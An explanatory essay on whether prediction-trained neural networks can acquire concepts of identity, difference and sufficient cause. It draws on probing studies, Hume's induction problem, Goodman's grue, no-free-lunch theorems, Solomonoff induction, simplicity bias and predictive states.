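# Can a learning agent acquire the concepts of identity, difference and sufficient cause without being programmed with them?

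## What it would mean to acquire these concepts without being programmed

Concept learning is the process by which a person, animal or machine comes to sort what it observes and draw conclusions from the sorting. Identity, difference and sufficient cause are so general that most other concepts depend on them. Identity is being one and the same thing, and difference is the absence of identity. A sufficient cause is a condition, or set of conditions, that is enough to bring about an effect. Philosophers have long disputed whether experience can teach such concepts or whether, as Immanuel Kant held, a mind must already have them to experience objects at all. Researchers can now test part of this dispute by training an artificial neural network only to predict what it will observe, then looking inside it for anything that works like a concept of sameness or of cause.

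### A ball, a push and a screen

A film shows a hand pushing a ball across a table. The ball rolls behind an upright screen, and a moment later a ball rolls out on the other side. A learner watches the film up to some frame and has to predict the rest.

Identity matters as soon as the ball is out of sight. The film no longer shows it, so a good prediction has to draw on what was visible earlier, which was a red ball with a scratch, moving at a certain speed. A learner that treats the ball coming out as the same ball that went in will predict a red, scratched ball at about the right moment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built films like this for *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, where a video model must generate the object's reappearance with its identity, size and direction of motion unchanged.

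Suppose instead that a ball comes out sooner than the first could have crossed. Or suppose a ball comes out on time, but when someone lifts the screen, another is still there. Either way there were two balls, and the count matters for what happens next, because catching one doesn't stop the other.

The strength of the push also matters. A light tap may leave the ball behind the screen, and a learner that always predicts a ball on the far side will then be wrong. Its prediction has to depend on whether the push was enough, which depends on the surroundings. A push that carries the ball across glass may fail on carpet or when a block stands in the way. Zhang and colleagues also include a case like this, in which a moving object meets a barrier with an opening that is sometimes wider than the object and sometimes narrower, so the learner can't safely assume that moving things keep moving.

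"The same ball" is ambiguous. Two new balls from one factory are the same in the sense that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Numerical identity is stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry characterises it as the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. By Leibniz's Law, if x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y. In practice, people often use the law to infer that if something is true of this ball and false of that one, they are two balls.

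Numerical identity and exact likeness can each occur without the other. A ball that picks up chalk behind a screen comes out looking different but is still the same ball. *Identity Over Time*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the similar example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. If someone behind the screen swaps the ball for an exact duplicate, the ball that comes out looks the same but is a different one. A learner therefore cannot establish numerical identity by comparing a frame from before with a frame from after, and has to use the path, the timing and the number of objects as evidence. If the swap makes no difference to any later frame, prediction gives the learner no reason to distinguish a swap from no swap.

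An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits this worry fairly well. It involves a theory about people, stated in a vocabulary that cannot distinguish between any two people with the same income. Within that theory, "has the same income as" passes every test for identity, but it fails once the vocabulary is rich enough to tell such people apart. Similarly, what functions as "the same ball" in a learner's predictions may only be "alike in every respect that has so far made a difference to the predictions".

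### Learning by prediction

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. From the frames of the film so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a guess at the next one. A training program compares the guess with the frame that actually came and scores the miss, for instance by squared distance:

error = Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, …, x₁)‖²

where f is the network. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have reduced the error, moves every weight a little in the better direction, and goes on to the next film. Whether the network has picked up anything general shows only on films that the engineers held back. A predictive learner is any system that training adjusts in this way, to reduce its error on observations it has not yet met. Language models are predictive learners too, with words or pieces of words in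 place of frames.

No line of this procedure mentions balls, but the hope is that the sorting arises anyway because it reduces error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge or describe it as a famous landmark of San Francisco, in any of hundreds of languages, and what follows depends on its being the same bridge each time. Training therefore favours an internal state that responds to all of these descriptions. By the same reasoning, training on films should favour some internal state that persists while the ball is behind the screen. But this argument only gives a reason to expect such a state, and there may be other ways to reduce the error.

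A network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output. The numbers it computes for a given input are its representation of that input, and researchers usually read this representation with a probe, which is a small classifier. They freeze the network, run it on films for which they know whether a ball is behind the screen, record the representation each time, and train the probe to tell from it whether the ball is there. The probe is often linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. If it also classifies new films correctly, the representation contains the information in a readable form.

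The probe has to be simple for this to mean much, because any internal state that varies with the input carries information about it, loosely speaking. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose signals already contain the identity of the object in view, though a simple reader could extract it only after much more processing. The raw film likewise contains every visible clue to the ball's journey. A powerful probe might do the extracting itself, or even score well by exploiting noise, a danger listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The paper also lists a more ordinary danger, that the probe may have found another property that correlates with the one of interest.

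### What counts as programming

The most direct way to program a concept is to write it as a rule. A designer can have the software open a record for every object and keep that record, including colour and speed, when the object goes behind something. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, mention ADEPT, a 2019 model built to maintain its estimates of objects while they are hidden. If such a system predicts the red ball, its designers deserve most of the credit.

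Designers can also favour a concept without stating it, through the architecture, the wiring that determines which numbers can affect which others. Some networks have separate "slots" that carry each object's identity from frame to frame. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case, in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to predict simulated planetary orbits. When the network could look back over 100 positions, probes recovered the geometry of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (R² measures fit, and 1 is perfect) and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could look back over only two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Nobody programmed in a law of force, and the number of past positions available to the network determined which description of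 the motion formed.

The training objective, the score that training tries to improve, can matter as much. An earlier experiment on orbits divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and scored the network on naming the right one, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues had their networks output the coordinates themselves and scored them by squared distance, which builds in nearness from the start. They then had to add noise to the training inputs, because otherwise small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

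Rules, architectures and objectives are built in, in the sense that they are in place before training starts. Data come later, but a designer chooses them too. Zhang and colleagues' training set has 1.5 million clips from 150 scene generators. People scripted how the objects move, including when the correct object comes back into view, instead of using a physics engine. In blind comparisons, human raters ranked the video model trained on these clips first among the four models that continue a given video. It seems partly a matter of words whether the model learned object permanence or people programmed it in through 1.5 million worked examples.

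Every learner has some architecture, objective and data, and needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one generalisation to another when both fit what it has seen. If all of this counts as programming, no learner is unprogrammed and the answer is trivially no. If only written rules count, the answer is almost as trivially yes, since even a network with a ready-made slot for every object would pass as unprogrammed. It may be better to ask how much of the concept the designer supplied. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that picking one concept out of all the possible ones takes information, so possessing a concept can be a matter of degree, measured by how much information is still needed to select it. One can then ask where the information came from.

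In the orbit experiment, Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because in Newton's mechanics, over short intervals, the present position and the one before it determine the next. A designer guided only by prediction error would have chosen a longer window, since longer windows predicted better. Some of the information that singled out Newton's description over Kepler's therefore came from people who already knew Newton's mechanics, even though "look only at the recent past" is a very general instruction that doesn't mention force or gravity.

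### Four grades of having a concept

"Having" a concept is no clearer than "programming" one. A learner may:

1. behave as if it had the concept;
2. contain the relevant information in a form that a probe can decode;
3. use that information, so that altering it alters the behaviour;
4. apply the concept to unfamiliar content.

A learner might acquire the concept of identity at one of these grades and not at another, so a simple yes or no is likely to mislead. The more demanding grade is not always the right one to ask about. Baker and colleagues, who similarly distinguish information a system could use from information it does use, hold that the different notions serve different inquiries.

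Behaviour is the easiest thing to test, but it proves the least. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that answers by looking up each input in an enormous table. A table with an entry for every possible film would predict the ball perfectly without any general record of a ball. Real networks can come surprisingly close to this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion until its predictions on new ones had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula they recovered made no physical sense and was different for each sample of solar systems. In three of the five samples, it left out distance altogether.

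Liu and colleagues later applied a linear probe to the patterns that this network assigns to coordinate values. The probe recovered even position only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four smeared clumps. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, so this does not prove that the information was absent. But the network made excellent predictions without a readily decodable representation of where the planet was and what was pulling on it.

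A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network that counted black shapes, from one to ten, without error. The network divides each picture into patches and keeps a representation of each patch. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the representation of a single shape's patch more than 90% of the time. Yet when they replaced that representation with one from a picture with a different count, the network's answer did not change. Something similar happens in language models. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials in which the model answered incorrectly.

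Xie and Alanwar studied V-JEPA 2, a video model with an encoder that turns frames into representations and a predictor that fills in the representations of regions hidden from it. After a box closes over a ball, a probe can still read the box's contents from the encoder for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the film. But the same probe finds the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closes.

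To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it, either by removing it or by amplifying it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed information that a probe had identified and found that a probe's success need not match the information's importance to the task. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used amplification after finding a feature inside their language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz report that when the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

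In the middle layers of the counting network, a probe read the count poorly, yet swapping one shape's representation could still change the answer from two to one. So a failed probe does not rule out use, and the grades are not strictly ordered.

It is harder to find a clear case of a model that uses a concept without extending it to new content. Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video model from Nvidia. When a stationary ball is hidden, the odds the model gives to its reappearance depend on whether the ball was there before, and this effect lasts for more than two seconds. This is a kind of use, since changing the history changes the prediction. The effect disappears when the ball travels inside a moving container. But moving containers are not unusual, so this may be a simpler failure than a failure to generalise.

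Experiments with the board game Othello test extension more directly. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on transcripts of games, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, which is hard to achieve without some trace of the position. They then gave the networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that had learned the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers when the positions differ. The trained transformer's agreement on identical boards was 0.70, against 0.71 for a transformer that had not been trained on any games, and its score for separating different boards was 0.62 against 0.84. The networks tended to lump together positions that allow the same next moves. The test measures only behaviour, so it does not establish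 how far the networks used the board when they predicted moves.

At least one network appears to reach all four grades on a narrow task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items are the same in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. It succeeded with items it had not seen in training. Interventions on its internal states also revealed intermediate quantities that play the role of "these two are the same" in the computation.

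Geiger and colleagues add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, a condition the four grades leave out. In the example of the accomplice behind the screen, some internal state of the learner might switch on for both the old ball and its twin. If that state stands for the old ball, its response to the twin is a mistake, but if it stands for any ball of that appearance, there is no mistake. Measurements of when the state switches on fit both readings equally well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it, or whether one of the two descriptions is simpler and predicts more. The learner can't make such a correction if it never gets any sign of the swap.

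## The regularity every learner has to assume

A learner may have watched a thousand films in which a ball goes behind a screen and comes out the same colour. To predict the colour of the next ball, it has to go beyond this data, which fits many different predictions equally well. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what could justify choosing one of them, and more recently mathematicians have counted the possible predictions.

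### Hume's argument

David Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in 1748. One example is bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they expect the next piece to nourish them too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's case against such inferences in eight premises, roughly these:

1. Every argument relies either on reasoning alone or on experience.
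2. The inference about the next piece of bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the Uniformity Principle).
3. Reasoning alone can establish only what one cannot deny without contradiction.
4. One can deny the Uniformity Principle without contradiction, so reasoning alone cannot establish it.
5. Any argument from experience for the principle presupposes the principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose its own conclusion, so experience cannot establish the principle either.
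7. If no argument supports the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the past bread to the next piece.
8. An inference that no chain of reasoning supports is unjustified.

So the inference about the next piece is unjustified.

It is hard to dispute that the Uniformity Principle could be false, because there is nothing contradictory in a story where bread starts to poison people tomorrow. Expecting the future to resemble the past has worked very well so far, but anyone who concludes from this that it will go on working is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

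Philosophers have attacked several of the other premises. Kant held that reasoning alone can give us knowledge about causes. Some commentators think Hume was only describing how people think and never meant to call the inference unjustified. Other philosophers hope to prove by reasoning alone that the next piece will *probably* nourish, which could be provable even if we can conceive that it won't. But assigning a probability requires weighting the possibilities, and the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

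Hume never doubted that people make these inferences, and attributed them to custom, or habit. A person who has often experienced flame and heat together cannot help expecting heat when they see a flame. Hume called this a kind of natural instinct, even though he held that every idea derives ultimately from sense experience. On his account, experience supplies the ideas of flame and heat, but the tendency to connect them is built into the mind.

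A neural network can predict well whether or not anyone can justify its predictions, so Hume's conclusion does not prevent us from training one. But the observation behind his conclusion still applies. The past films alone do not determine what to predict for the next film, so the prediction also depends on the learner's inductive bias.

### Grue

A learner that assumes only that nature is uniform still cannot determine which patterns to extend. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. A person who extends the pattern "green" expects emeralds first dug up in 2031 to be green, while a person who extends "grue" expects them to be blue. Both expect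 the future to resemble the past, and they disagree only about in what respect it will.

People naturally object that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by adding a second word, *bleen*, for things that are examined before 2030 and are blue, or are not examined before then and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so to them our word would be the one with a date in its definition. Which pattern looks like a cheat therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

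If every training film fits the generalisation that a ball keeps its colour behind a screen, every film also fits the generalisation that a ball keeps its colour behind the screens in those films and turns blue behind any other.

Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. That may describe human practice, but an untrained network has no past predictions to draw on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that the riddle arguably already shows that Hume's principle is empty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds that a formal procedure for choosing the right respects does not help much, because someone then has to choose the procedure.

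### Four ways to finish a table

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a theorem that quantifies this problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with bowls of oats that may or may not be tasty, but the same count applies to a ball rolling behind a screen.

Suppose that films differ in three yes-or-no respects: whether the push is strong, whether the surface is smooth and whether the path is clear. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of film, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning each kind the label "comes out" or "stays". The learner has seen six of the eight kinds. In all six either the push was weak or the surface was rough, and the ball stayed behind the screen. The two kinds it has not seen both have a strong push on a smooth surface, one with the path blocked and one with it clear. There are four ways to complete the table. Here is how many of the two unseen kinds three different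 rules get right under each:

| Path blocked | Path clear | "It always stays" | "It comes out only if the path is clear too" | "A strong push on a smooth surface is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| stays | comes out | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| comes out | stays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| comes out | comes out | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | **Average** | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

The remaining possible rule, that the ball comes out only when something blocks it, also averages one of two. Most readers will think the second row is right and this last rule is absurd, because they already know what blocks do. The six films contain no evidence of what a block does to a ball that would otherwise get across.

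The same holds for any number of inputs and labels. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen, and for any unseen input, exactly one in k of those functions gives each label. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. With two labels, every learning rule gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

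The No Free Lunch theorem covers every learning rule, including perverse ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares two scientists who test the same set of favourite algorithms on data held back for testing. One uses the algorithm that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Without some assumption about the world, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis.

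Experience with earlier problems and billions of years of evolution can strengthen a bias that already exists, but they cannot produce one from a start that favors no possibility over another. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same count one level up, with each earlier problem as an observation and the next problem as an unseen case. The earlier problems then leave every possible next problem equally open. Their example is a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives the day if it answers the day's number with the same number. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the initial population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in nineteen will handle a new number on the fourth day. Hume made the same point about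 past success by arguing that the appeal to it is circular, whereas this argument relies on counting.

### Why likeness needs a weighting

Satosi Watanabe's 1969 theorem of the ugly duckling is a problem for the idea that a learner could get by without a theory of the world, using only the weaker policy of treating similar things alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald list the theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results.

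If similarity is measured by counting the classes that two objects both belong to, any two different objects are equally similar, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Take three balls, a, b and c, of which a and b are red and c is blue. Intuitively a is more like b than like c. There are eight possible classes of these balls: the empty one, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The two red balls are both in two of them, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, but a and c are also both in two, and so are b and c. With n objects, any two are both in 2ⁿ⁻² classes, since each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out.

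A learner has to give some classes more weight than others in order to generalise, and those weights have to come from somewhere. If it finds out only that the red ball a belongs to some unknown class, four classes remain possible, of which two contain the other red ball, b, and two contain the blue ball, c. Unless it gives colour more weight than other features, it has no more reason to extend the label to b than to c. Perhaps {a, b} is a real class, the red balls, and {a, c} is an arbitrary one, though if a and c both have a scratch, {a, c} is the class of scratched balls. Either way, calling a class arbitrary means giving it less weight than others.

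The unweighted count still separates identity from difference. Ball a belongs to four classes, so it shares four with itself and only two with anything else. But the count doesn't capture degrees of difference, which a learner needs to estimate whether a slightly chalky ball that rolls out from behind a screen is the one that went in.

### Worlds without structure

It is strange to care about an average over every possible labelling. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all labellings equal probability amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, since each new label is then a fair coin toss however many the learner has seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object similarly in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, using compression. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of binary strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits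 or more. Nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average are therefore noise, whereas the real data sets that Goldblum and colleagues tried compress well.

Wolpert's reply to this kind of criticism was that the burden is on users of an algorithm to show that the real world is one where it works. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden is at least as much on Wolpert to justify the equal weighting. They seem to be right. They also point out that a weaker claim doesn't depend on averaging. For any rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. This happens, for example, when the true labels of the unseen cases are the opposite of what the rule predicts and the other rule always gives those true labels. So every such rule has an inductive bias, whether or not Wolpert's equal weighting is justified.

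They then argue that this is less alarming than it sounds, because many standard algorithms were never meant to work from data alone. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, takes both data and a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to hypotheses. The prior states the assumptions for the problem at hand, and the algorithm provably does well if they are right. On this view, Hume was wrong to look for one assumption behind all induction, because the fact that every inference needs an assumption does not mean that they all need the same one.

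The philosopher John Norton goes further in this direction with his material theory of induction. He holds that there are no general rules of induction and that particular facts justify each inference. If one sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C, we can reasonably conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element usually agree in such properties. We can't draw the same conclusion from one sample of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. This is a convincing description of how scientists reason. But scientists had to learn that samples of an element agree, and that inference relied on other facts, which also had to come from somewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that it is far from clear that Norton can avoid an endless regress. For a network that starts with no facts, the regress ends at whatever the designer built in.

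Gerhard Schurz's approach, meta-induction, tries to avoid assuming anything about the world. The learner collects the predictions of every method it has access to and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. Suppose there are eight methods and each starts with a weight of one eighth. If the best method gave the events that happened a probability of p, the weighted mixture gave them at least p/8. If error is measured in bits, as −log₂ of that probability, the mixture's total error is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits more than the best method's, however many predictions it makes and even if an adversary picks the events. This is a theorem whose proof doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past, so it avoids the circularity Hume identified. If ordinary induction has been the best method so far, the learner therefore has a reason to keep relying on it.

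However, the guarantee is only that the mixture does about as well as the best of the eight methods, so if all eight are useless, the mixture is too. If all eight ignore what happened before the ball went behind the screen, the meta-inductive learner will never learn to expect a red one, so its bias now lies in its list of methods.

### Weighting programs by their length

A natural next step is to put every method on the list. Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to this in 1964. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a program made of random coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs are much likelier than long ones. The weight of a sequence x is the total chance of hitting a program whose output begins with x:

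M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the shortest stretches of coin flips that make the computer print x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). A program that prints 0101… for ever can be very short. One that prints 0101… and switches to zeros after the thousandth bit has to contain the number 1000, which takes about ten extra bits, so it gets around a thousandth of the weight. This is a precise version of the complaint that "grue" mentions a date.

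The guarantee has the same form as the one for eight methods. A predictor that can be written as a program of ℓ bits beats Solomonoff's by at most about ℓ bits in total, however long the sequence. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's procedure, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of this, which goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing, as the next bit, one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, so it has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it.

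The dependence on a programming language is more serious for the question of what a learner must assume. A program in one language runs in another if one adds a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. Over an endless sequence that constant matters less and less. But every learner has finite data, and for any given stretch of data there are languages in which the constant swamps everything. In a language with a basic instruction for "switch after the thousandth bit", the sequence that switches may be the simpler one. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that "simplicity" can come to cover any preference whatever. They show this with the numbers 4, 8 and 11 from the example of the creatures. The function f(x) = x returns all three unchanged, but so does

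g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with remainders taken after division by 19. At 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each also belongs to a family of just 361 functions, so one can't prefer f on the ground that its family is smaller.

They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. The predictor gets all the information that a learner already has, including its software and stored data, and favours programs that are short given that information. From our position f is accessible after a single example, whereas nobody would have picked out g without first seeing all three. They prove that any rival that does much better must contain information about the data that the learner did not have. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it also makes the bias depend on what a particular learner starts with, so one still has to ask who or what supplied that. Sterkenburg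 doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's predictor. It succeeds in the long run because every program gets some weight, and one can describe the same predictors mathematically without mentioning short programs.

### What an untrained network favours

Nobody programs Solomonoff's weighting into a neural network. An engineer chooses an architecture, sets the weights at random and starts training. But a network with random weights doesn't compute a random function.

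Goldblum and colleagues had untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generate strings of ten binary symbols. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2. The untrained models produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and training on text strengthened this tendency. The same team also turned tables of airline delays and similar data into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, although the arrangement of neighbouring pixels carried no useful information.

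How strong such a preference has to be is the subject of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025). They used networks that take seven bits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set the weights at random a hundred million times, noted which function each network computed, and estimated its complexity K by compressing the list of its 128 answers. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and the two almost exactly cancel:

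2^K × 2^−K = 1

so a random network is about as likely to land at one level of complexity as at another. Without the bias, practically every random network would compute something with no pattern in it.

They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function, but as complexity increased, the number of functions grew faster than the probability of each one fell. When they trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64, those with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions fitting the 64 examples did no better than chance, as Wolpert's theorem predicts. All of them did badly on very complex targets. Wider initial weights also reduced accuracy on handwritten digits and small photographs, where nobody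 can list all the functions.

It is less clear how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared ordinary training with a hypothetical procedure that draws weights at random until the network fits every training example. They estimated how well random drawing would do on new images for three architectures and for 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Ordinary training did better, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew. So gradient descent seems to add a useful bias of its own when there is little data, while the architecture accounts for more of the result as the data increases.

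"Simple" also means different things for different networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures in current use, including how rapidly the output varies and how many flat pieces make up the function. For transformers, the relevant measure appears to be sensitivity, meaning how many single-bit changes to an input would change the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers almost never compute functions for which every input has at least one bit that would change the answer if flipped. One such function is FIRST, whose output depends only on whether the first bit is a 1. FIRST is easy to describe in English, yet the theory predicts that transformers will be effectively unable to learn it.

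A stronger preference for simplicity is not always better. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year in which researchers used the extreme simplicity bias of transformers to construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn. It also cites networks designed to favour complexity, so the usual preference for simplicity depends on how networks are usually designed.

More data can overcome a preference for simple functions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat learning as minimising the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. A more complicated rule is worth adopting once it saves more bits in describing the data than it adds in describing the rule. If a rule that tracks the ball's path takes 20 more bits to describe than one that matches its colour, but saves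 a tenth of a bit per film, it gives a shorter total description after 200 films. Before that, a learner of this kind would treat any red ball as the same ball. In their experiments on a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this theory predicts.

### Assumptions that do not mention objects

Hume's argument and the no-free-lunch theorem show that a learner must make assumptions, but not what those assumptions must be about. The weighting 2^−K, for example, applies to lists of zeros and ones whatever the digits stand for, and has no term for a ball or a push. The no-free-lunch theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that the concept of an object or a cause must be built in. That conclusion also requires the premise that no bias free of such concepts would pick out the right generalisations from the data a learner can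 actually get.

That premise may well be true. In the example of the eight kinds of film, the simplest way to finish the table is to assume that the ball always stays, and a learner with a strong preference for simple functions would predict that it stays even after a strong push on a smooth, clear surface. This alone is not much of a worry, because a single film of that kind would correct the mistake. The correct rule, "it comes out if all three conditions hold", is still a short description. But it is short because the films were already sorted by push, surface and path. A learner that gets only pixels doesn't have these categories, so it first has to apply its preference for simplicity to pixels. A rule that takes one line to state in terms of balls and surfaces may be enormously complicated in terms of pixels.

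## Telling situations apart in order to predict

A learner without ready-made categories such as "ball" or "screen" could still sort situations by using its record of what came before and what came after. It would group two pasts together if the same things tend to follow them, and separate them otherwise. A perfect predictor provably has to draw every distinction this rule draws, which is the strongest theoretical reason to expect training on prediction alone to produce some form of sameness and difference.

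### Sorting pasts by their futures

The first example in *The Elusive Present* (2015) is the "golden mean process", a source that emits an endless string of 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always emits a 0, and after a 0 it emits either symbol equally often, so a typical stretch is 0100101000.

The string has infinitely many possible pasts, but they fall into two kinds for prediction, because only the last symbol affects what comes next. After a 1, the next symbol is certain to be 0. After a 0, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pasts 0100 and 1010 therefore count as the same situation, even though they differ in three of their four symbols. Changing only the last symbol of 0100 gives 0101, which counts as a different situation.

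Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, give the general definition. Two histories u and v are equivalent when

Pr(future | u) = Pr(future | v)

for every future of every length. A predictive state is a class of histories that are all equivalent in this sense. The relation holds between any history and itself, it holds in both directions, and if it links u to v and v to w it also links u to w. It therefore sorts all histories into classes that don't overlap.

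Numerical identity has those three features too, but so does the relation "has the same income as". Histories in the same predictive state are the same only in this weaker sense, since they are alike only in the respects that affect what comes later. A history with an undetectable swap behind the screen therefore belongs to the same predictive state as one without it.

The number of states and how often each occurs determine how much a predictor has to remember. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) compares several simple sources. A biased coin has one state and requires no memory, because past flips don't help predict later ones. A string that alternates 0101… has two equally common states, so predicting it requires one bit of memory. The golden mean process is in its "just emitted a 0" state two thirds of the time, so it requires about 0.918 bits. A source whose 1s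 come only in blocks of even length requires the same amount, but its state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A 0 followed by two 1s therefore leads to the same state as a 0 followed by forty 1s, and no window of fixed length is always long enough to determine the state.

### Why fewer distinctions will not do

All the histories in a predictive state give the same probabilities for what happens next, so a learner that remembers only the state predicts as well as one that remembers the whole history.

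A learner that merges two states predicts worse because it has to give one forecast for both. That forecast is a mixture, and a mixture of different forecasts is always more uncertain than those forecasts are on average. In the golden mean process, a learner that ignores the last symbol can only give 1 a probability of one third every time, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty per symbol. A learner that tracks the last symbol has one bit of uncertainty after a 0 and none after a 1, or two thirds of a bit on average. Merging the two states therefore adds about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty per symbol.

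Splitting a state, by contrast, does not harm prediction. A learner could remember the last two symbols and sort histories into those ending in 00, 10 and 01. Its forecasts would be just as good, but it would need 1.58 bits of memory because it separates 00 from 10 unnecessarily. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any sorting that predicts as well as the predictive states must make all of their distinctions and may make more. The predictive states are therefore the smallest summary that predicts optimally. They are also the only summary of that size, apart from possible differences in how histories of probability zero are classified.

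The theorem shows that perfect prediction requires a learner to tell different situations apart, but doesn't require it to treat equivalent ones alike. A learner with unlimited memory could store every history separately and still predict perfectly, provided it had the right forecast for each. A real learner is pushed to group histories because its memory is limited and because what it finds out about one history helps with another only if it groups them together. How it groups them depends on its inductive bias.

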